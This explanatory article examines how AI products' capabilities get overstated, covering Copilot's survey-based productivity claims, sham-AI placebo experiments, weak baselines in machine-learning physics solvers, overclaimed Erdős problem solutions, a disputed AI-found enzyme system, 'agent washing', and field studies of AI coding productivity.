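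Even a fair test misleads if the user's cases differ from the test cases. Suppose the software from the earlier email firm example settles 95% of simple emails and 20% of complicated ones. If 80% of the emails in the trial were simple, the score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80%. In an office where only 47% are simple, it would settle about 55%. The different mix of emails accounts for the firm's whole 25-point gap between *T* and *D*, without any cheating. A buyer who gets separate scores for simple and complicated emails can do this calculation before paying.

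### Small errors in long tasks

A score for single answers can also give a poor idea of how a system will handle a job with many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

A seller could truthfully advertise this tool as 95% accurate per step, although it fails at nearly two-thirds of its jobs. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

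Error correction can greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose a check catches 80% of mistakes, never rejects correct work, and gives the system one more attempt at each step where it catches a mistake, with the same 95% chance of success. The success rate per step becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 79%. That chance is 59% if the check catches half the mistakes and 95% if it catches them all.

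The 36% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any system that can find its own mistakes. A program that writes software can run tests after each change and fix whatever fails, while one that drafts contracts gets no error message when it writes a plausible but wrong clause.

Real mistakes also tend to cluster. If the system gets 99% of steps right on easy jobs and 91% on hard ones, and there are equally many of each, its average is still 95%. It completes 82% of the easy jobs and 15% of the hard ones, or about 48% overall. Clustering raises the completion rate here, but it makes second attempts less useful, because a system that misread the instructions once will probably misread them again.

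### The Microsoft Copilot decision

A seller can ask customers whether a product helped instead of testing it. Microsoft advertised 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and its other office programs, with the claim that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks. The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed this and other Copilot claims in June 2025. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), NAD found that the study behind the figures showed that users perceived themselves as more productive, which was not "a good fit" for an objective claim. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

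Microsoft's exact percentages, tied to weeks of use, suggest that somebody measured an improvement in people's work, even though the wording in BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report* (2025) includes the phrase "users say they are more productive". Microsoft could have defended that phrase as literally a claim about what people said.

Users can feel faster because a tool takes over the tedious part of a task, even if checking its output uses up the time saved. The percentages also don't show the size of any gain, since someone who saves two minutes a week counts the same as someone who saves a day.

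A rise from 67% to 75% in the share of users who feel more productive wouldn't prove that the benefit grows with practice. If 67 of 100 users feel more productive and 11 of the other 33 give up on the tool, 75% of the remaining users will feel more productive, even though nobody has changed their mind. Copilot's users may still have been right about the benefit, but confirming it would require measuring their productivity.

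NAD upheld several other claims. It found reasonable support for saying that Copilot can summarise material and draft new content, and decided that the undisclosed limits on these functions didn't affect how people used Copilot. Microsoft also had evidence that Copilot helps users "get up to speed in less time" and carry out specific tasks in Word and other programs.

NAD did object to Microsoft's description of Business Chat, a chat tool sold under the same Copilot name. Words such as "seamlessly" implied that work would pass between programs with few manual steps, but Business Chat needed manual steps to generate a document in another program. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose such limits clearly. Microsoft had permanently dropped some other productivity claims during the inquiry, so NAD didn't assess those. The company disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the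 recommendations.

### One mouse, three descriptions

A product's description can also make people feel that it is helping them. To test this, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students use an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. One promised no help. Another promised that machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up the cursor over long distances. The third promised that AI would adjust the cursor using heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat readings from a sensor under the left hand.

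Neither AI system existed. To make the story convincing, the researchers displayed technical pop-up windows and staged a small connection error. When they asked about deception at the end, no participant had suspected any.

Each participant made 675 clicks, alternating between targets of various sizes and distances, and the order of the descriptions varied. The researchers analysed the clicks with Fitts' law, a 1954 formula that relates the time needed to hit a target to its difficulty, log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A target 32 pixels wide and 512 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(32) = 5 bits. Someone who hits it in 0.9 seconds has a throughput of about 5.6 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. The researchers adjusted *W* for the scatter of each person's clicks, so that fast but sloppy clicking didn't look efficient.

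| Measure | No AI promised | Predictive AI promised | Biosensor AI promised | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 | Significant (*p* < .001) |
| Workload (0–100, lower is easier) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 | Not significant (*p* = .46) |
| Usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 | Tests disagree (*p* = .02 and .10) |
| Error rate | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% | Not significant (*p* = .29) |
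| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 | Not significant (*p* = .68) |

Both promises of AI raised expectations by about two points on a seven-point scale. Performance barely changed, and participants' workload ratings afterwards did not differ significantly. The usability result is less clear. An analysis of variance found a difference, but the scores violated its assumption of normality, and the Friedman test, which does not assume normality, found none. If the lower score for the biosensor version is real, it may be because participants had to keep one hand on a sensor rather than because of the label.

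In interviews, most participants nevertheless reported noticing some AI support. They described the supposedly predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements. The predictive feature didn't exist, but an advertiser could have used these sincere remarks as testimonials for it.

The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. Nearly all the students came from technical subjects, and a mouse is a very familiar device. People with less technical knowledge, or people using a product new to them, might react differently.

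The design has two further weaknesses. Participants heard that two of the three versions would help them, then rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, so a high rating may show little more than that they believed the description. The experiment also had no version that promised help without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of promising assistance. It is still good evidence that a false promise of AI assistance raises expectations.

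### Other studies of the AI label

An earlier experiment also found that a false description could change people's impressions without changing their results. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, falsely told some people solving word puzzles that an AI was adjusting the difficulty for them. In the first analysis, which covered 255 people, those who thought the system was responding to their errors expected to do better than the control group did, and rated themselves higher afterwards. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, against 70.6% in the control group, a difference well within chance.

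In that experiment, a story about an AI that monitored people through their webcams had no significant effect on expectations or self-ratings. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the webcam story. The story raised their ratings of their own performance, again without a significant change in errors.

Belief can sometimes also affect behaviour. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which sham AI did improve reaction time and speed. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study in which even sceptics expected AI to perform well. *Use of AI*, from the Munich university LMU, describes an experiment in which people took more risks when they believed AI was helping them.

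This creates a problem for companies that try out software before buying it, because part of the improvement employees report may come from knowing which program is the new AI tool. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with a sham version, as drug trials do with a placebo. Companies are unlikely to build a fake product for a trial, but they can measure employees' finished work as well as ask their opinions.

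Calling a system "AI" doesn't always improve people's opinion of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people about systems described by one of ten terms. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more competent than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model". But the term made no significant difference when they judged whether the system or a human would do better at thirteen specific tasks.

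In a second experiment, 622 people read about either a human manager or a computer system that assigned work to employees or evaluated them. Overall, they trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model", so people may consider AI powerful and still not want it to evaluate their work. The effect of the term partly depended on the task. The statistical model got the best ratings for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning work.

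Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in a paper also titled *AI Washing*, looked at what people did with advice under different labels. As Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, explains, participants in this kind of experiment make a numerical estimate, receive advice and then revise their answer. The weight they give the advice is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

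How closely people follow advice can be measured by how far they move their estimate towards it. Someone who starts at 40, is advised 50 and settles on 42 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. In two experiments with 120 participants, people followed human advisers more closely when the label suggested greater expertise. Changing an algorithm's label had no significant effect on how closely people followed its advice. They did describe the algorithms differently, so a survey about the label would have exaggerated its influence.

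In medicine, the "AI" label can put people off. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 participants read identical advice attributed to an AI, a human physician or both. Participants were biased against the advice when it was labelled as involving AI, even if a physician was said to be supervising. A company selling medical advice software may therefore have a reason to play down its use of AI, which would keep from patients information that evidently matters to them.

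## Old problems presented as new AI achievements

A company can make an old problem look like a new AI achievement by comparing its system with a poor version of the existing method, announcing a known answer as a discovery, or renaming an existing product. The system may work as described, but the audience gets a false idea of what the AI has added.

### Winning against a weak baseline

Calling a new method "faster" or "more accurate" is meaningful only in comparison with an existing method, called the baseline. If the baseline is weak, meaning slower or less accurate than the best existing method, the new method looks better than it is.

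*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines weak baselines in research on fluids. To predict how air flows over a wing, engineers solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then calculates an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get similar answers in less time.

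The review found 82 papers that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard one. Of these, 76 reported that the machine-learning solver was faster. Sixty of those 76 papers (79%) used a weak baseline, two more may have done so, and only 14 appeared to make a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so they may have missed some weak baselines.

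They judged each comparison by two rules. The first was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard solver takes 512 seconds to simulate a two-dimensional flow on a fine grid, and an AI trained on its output takes 5.12 seconds. The developer advertises the AI as "100 times faster", but its answers are less accurate.

An engineer who can accept the AI's accuracy can also use a coarser grid. If each cell is eight times wider in both directions, the grid has 1/64 as many cells. Wider cells often allow longer time steps, and if these are also eight times longer, the work falls by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. For a common type of solver, the error grows with the square of the cell width, so it becomes 64 times larger.

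| Method | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solver, fine grid | 0.05% | 512 seconds |
| AI solver | 3.2% | 5.12 seconds |
| Standard solver, coarse grid | 3.2% | 1 second |

At equal accuracy, the AI is about five times slower than the standard solver. The faulty comparison would also make the standard solver 512 times faster than itself, an absurd result that McGreivy and Hakim use to explain the rule.

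Their second rule is to compare the AI with an efficient existing method. If a standard algorithm takes 60 seconds and a better one takes half a second at the same accuracy, an AI that takes 5 seconds is 12 times faster than the standard algorithm but 10 times slower than the better one. Choosing the right algorithm for a given equation takes expertise, so a machine-learning team can break this rule without realising it.

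McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline beat the AI in seven of them. These are five of the ten results:

| Problem | Reported result for the AI | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, another paper | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
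| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The first row comes from the most cited paper in the review. Its AI solver was still a real improvement, but a sevenfold speedup might not save as much computing time as it took to build the solver. Suppose an AI takes 1 second where the best standard method takes 7, and its developers ran 1,000 simulations of 512 seconds each to produce training data. They would need to use the AI about 85,000 times to recover the computing time spent on those simulations, and more to recover the time spent on training.

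The seven losses out of ten can't be generalized to the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. Their search also ended in April 2023 and left out weather, climate and solid materials. The 79% figure is more reliable because it covers every paper they could find within those limits.

They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. A second comparison is less convincing. Of the 76 papers that reported beating a standard solver, 80% gave the relative speed or amount of computation in the abstract, compared with 8% of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a technique known to be much slower than standard solvers at this task. But papers had to compare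 speeds to be included in the first group and not in the second, so part of the difference comes from how the papers were selected.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute the problem to well-meaning researchers working under bad incentives. That explanation fits most of their evidence, but it fits less well for three papers that gave a comparison with a weak baseline in the abstract and one with a stronger baseline later in the text. Those researchers had the less flattering result but put the more flattering one where more people would read it.

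### A simple sum and a strong forecast

Biologists have found a similar problem with AI models that predict how changing the activity of particular genes affects a cell. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models trained on large collections of cell data.

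One test used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects together. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. None of the seven models predicted the effects more accurately than this baseline.

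Adding two genes' separate effects can't reveal whether the genes interact, which is often what a biologist wants to know, but the deep-learning models did poorly at that too. The result applies to the models tested in 2025, and a later model could pass the test. Researchers could have run this baseline in minutes before using large amounts of computing power for training.

In weather forecasting, AI has beaten a strong baseline. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, widely considered the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine.

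The European Centre then built its own AI system and began running it operationally beside its physics-based model in February 2025. The Centre reported that the AI system was up to 20% better on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. This is unusually good evidence, because the Centre also made the baseline and had a strong incentive to defend it. But the AI systems still depend on physics-based models, which helped reconstruct the decades of weather records used to train them and help estimate the current conditions from which each forecast starts.

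### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for some of them. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to keep track of them. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as "open".

It is hard to establish that such a problem is open because, as Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), both the problems and their solutions are scattered across old papers. Sawhney eventually found one solution in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title with almost no useful keywords to search for.

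On 11 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that its GPT-5 model had solved one of the problems "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others.

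Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The problems were "listed as open", as Sellke had said, but it was false to call them "previously unsolved". Many readers took Weil to mean that the model had produced ten new proofs.

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

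Bubeck had also written about the results, using the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either locating a proof or inventing one. The Decoder points out that he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. He deleted the post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that nobody he knows believes this defence. Bubeck later wrote in a longer explanation that he had been excited about AI helping researchers navigate existing knowledge. His account is supported by his post of 11 October, where he said openly that the solution was old. But that post doesn't excuse the later wording, because many readers of the second announcement would not have seen the first.

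The literature search was valuable. A mathematician who doesn't know about an old proof may spend months rediscovering it, and an old method may help with a problem that is still open. Bloom called GPT-5's searching "useful and impressive enough" and saw "no need to describe it as something it's not!" An accurate announcement would have said that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open.

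### From forgotten proofs to new ones

Two young AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that winter. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Barreto posted an AI proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

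This differed from the October episode because the AI had produced a proof, and Barreto was wrong only about whether it was the first. A rediscovery can be good evidence of mathematical ability if the model worked the proof out, but it is weaker evidence if the model had seen the old proof in training, and outsiders usually can't check whether it had.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof of Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. He and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to find the argument and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, to check its logic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier proofs of problems supposedly solved by AI, searched for an earlier proof of this one and found none. Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians on the site recognised as solved autonomously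 by AI with no known earlier solution.

Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had searched through 700 conjectures marked "open" on Bloom's site and had answers to 13. Most of these answers were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts eight such answers and five that appear to be new, while Quanta Magazine counts nine and four.

Later solutions were more important. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that people had worked on the problem for 60 years. The model's proof was less than a page long and did not use their probability-based approach.

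On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. This time, nine leading mathematicians examined the proof, and their comments were published with the announcement. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

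Weil's post was still false, because people had already solved the ten problems in it. But anyone who concluded from the October embarrassment that language models could only look things up was out of date less than three months later.

Mistaken claims of novelty remain common enough to plan for. Volunteers keep a register of AI work on the Erdős problems, which *From Solvers to Research* summarises up to 30 June 2026. The register lists at least 57 results that AI produced without significant human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody later found comparable earlier work. About 30% of these results (24 of 81) therefore had a precedent, and the share could rise as people keep looking.

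The proportion was higher when researchers ran an AI system on open questions about Banach spaces, an area of mathematical analysis. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports 126 apparently new full solutions, 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 116 whose answers followed from published results. Two-thirds of the 382 answers were old or implied by old work. The researchers say that even the apparently new ones are provisional until specialists have searched the literature more thoroughly. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but it can't certify that nobody has published it before.

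### The disputed enzyme system

Settling who came first is even harder when the earlier work is unpublished. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now a gene-editing tool, also began with biologists noticing unusual repeats in DNA.

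About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 reports. Anthropic announced a system called ART, which combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Biologists already knew of the reverse transcriptase, but Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

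Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. He told *The New York Times* that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The team had not published the work, but it had shared some of it with Claude, which it used to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

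Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre told her outlet that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the company suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Nobody has presented public evidence that Mestre's work reached the search. Both sides may be right about priority, since one team can know about a pattern for a year without publishing it and another can then find it independently. Dated drafts from Copenhagen would help show who saw the pattern first, but they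 would not show how Claude found it.

Anthropic's documents describe the human role in some detail. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes the search as running "without human intervention" until it delivered its written reports to people. In the later analysis, the human authors directed the work while Claude wrote and ran the code, and human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin gave the people more credit, describing four of them as senior molecular biologists, and said such AI systems are good at "grunt work" under expert direction.

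Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. That standard is too strict, since the repeats that led to CRISPR were worth reporting before anyone understood them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the new finding "genuinely intriguing".

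The comparison with CRISPR is more likely to mislead. In laboratory tests, an infecting virus caused the repeats to be copied into short RNA molecules, which suggests that the repeats have a function. But the technical report said that the enzyme had not been shown to be active, and nobody had shown that ART could edit genes. Anthropic said in its announcement that the function was unknown. A reader who sees "CRISPR-like" in a headline may still expect a new gene-editing tool, although the resemblance so far is in the layout of the DNA.

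### Old automation sold as "AI agents"

A seller can skip the research and rename an existing product. In an extreme case, Cox Media Group resold email lists that it marketed as "AI listening". More often, a company renames its working office software an "AI agent".

Most buyers understand an AI agent to be a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. Older automation follows steps written in advance. Robotic process automation, for example, repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounting program. In June 2025 Gartner warned about "agent washing", in which vendors rename chatbots, assistants and robotic process automation as agents without adding much ability to act independently. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents did.

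That estimate is hard to check because Gartner didn't publish the list. The estimate is also old. Developers can build a working agent much more easily now than in mid-2025, so some products that were agents only in name then may be real agents now. Sellers can also defend their labels because the terms are broad. Computer scientists have long used "agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including a thermostat, and they have counted programs made of hand-written rules as AI since the field's early decades.

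Renaming old software as AI can cost a buyer money even if the software performs as well as before. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, its existing software processes 70% of them, and a clerk handles the other 3,000 at $4 each. The vendor then renames the software an "accounts agent". If the company expects it to process 90%, it will expect to save 2,000 × $4 = $8,000 a month in clerical work, and may accept a much higher subscription. But the software still processes 70%, so the company doesn't get those savings. Describing the office mouse as AI had the same effect in research, raising expectations without changing performance.

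The buyer can expose this by testing the product on a case nobody programmed it to handle. If a supplier splits one order between two deliveries and sends a single invoice, fixed software will probably reject the invoice because its amount matches neither delivery. An agent might look up both delivery notes, add the amounts and approve the payment. The buyer should try several such cases, since the vendor may have written a rule for any one of them.

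Many products fall in between. A vendor may add a language model that reads customers' emails in ordinary English and passes each request to the same fixed rules as before. This is an improvement if customers used to choose from a confusing menu, but the system still can't handle requests the rules don't cover.

Software that follows fixed rules is sometimes a better purchase than an agent. If a fraudster writes to say that a supplier's bank details have changed, software that can't interpret the message will do nothing, while an agent might update the details and send the money to the fraudster. A company that needs the same action every time may have good reason to buy ordinary automation and to pay only the usual price for it.

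### When an AI version is worth having

An AI system can be useful without solving a new problem if it does an old job at lower cost, covers more cases, is easier to use, or gives more accurate results for the same money. The buyer should compare it with the best existing option and include the cost of correcting mistakes.

Suppose a company sorts 1,000 customer complaints by topic. Its old software costs $20 and gets 85% right, while an AI system costs $50 and gets 92% right. The old software makes 150 mistakes and the AI makes 80. If each mistake costs *c* dollars to fix, the AI is cheaper overall when

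50 + 80*c* < 20 + 150*c*,

which means when *c* is more than about 43 cents. At $3 a mistake, the AI costs $290 in total and the old software $470. At 20 cents a mistake, the old software wins, $50 to $66. An advertisement that mentioned only accuracy or only price would leave out what the buyer needs to decide.

An AI literature search can be useful because it covers questions nobody had the time to look up, even if the AI is no better than a person on any single case. A specialist could search the literature on one Erdős problem more carefully than GPT-5 did, but few would do it for 700 problems, most of them outside their own area.

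An AI system that is slower than standard methods in a fair comparison can still be worth using if it is easier to use. McGreivy and Hakim note that even experienced researchers can struggle to predict which standard method will work best on a given equation. A small engineering firm without an expert in these methods might sensibly pay for an AI solver that is five times slower than the best alternative, if its staff can use it without choosing an algorithm or a grid. The seller should then advertise the solver as easy to use, not as fast. It should also say which shapes and flows the solver was tested on, because a firm without an expert is less likely to notice a wrong answer.

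## How far AI products fall short in use, and where they have caught up

The best measurements of AI products in use come from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their software keeps a dated record of every change. Results range from people working more slowly with AI tools to a company doubling its chosen measure of output. Much of that difference comes from when researchers measured and what they counted.

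### A trial that contradicted its participants

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude models from early 2025.

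| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The programmers, before the work | −24% |
| The programmers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, but even the lower end is a slight slowdown, far from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had made.

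The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they still thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Users in Microsoft's Copilot survey could have made the same mistake.

The slowdown probably had several causes. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned that the result could be different for small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

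AI coding assistants had already increased output in other settings. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that those with an early assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more. These gains are compatible with a slowdown among experienced developers, since a tool can help a newcomer and get in the way of someone who has known the code for years.

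### The follow-up with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

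Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If programmers keep half of the 40 out of the experiment, AI speeds up only 20 of the remaining 80 tasks, and the measured saving is 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fits that view. Its reanalysis found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

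The 19% slowdown is therefore a historical result about early-2025 tools, not a fact about current ones.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

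*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that were later reversed did not rise.

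It's less clear how much of the doubling was caused by AI. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then rose further as they used it more. By April 2026, a typical user's gain had reached about 1.5 times, measured against colleagues in the same month. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once, so it could have come from better models and automated reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. He and his colleagues estimate AI's total effect at between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure depends on the method. Some stricter estimates put the average gain after adoption at only about 14%, though these probably miss gains that build up with use.

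The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, although people who were already productive may use AI more. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The weaker result in older repositories fits METR's finding that AI slowed work on large, mature projects.

The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, because the company's total pull requests rose 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. A flat reversal rate is reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be very hard to maintain in two years.

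This company had modern code, keen managers and no limit on AI spending. He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

### Why a large gain shrinks on the way to the customer

A merged change still has to reach customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined these later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

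| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 is the study's widely reported 180% increase in coding activity. Comparing it with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, which can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, still far more than releases.

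Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in the three months after release, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. More of the new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

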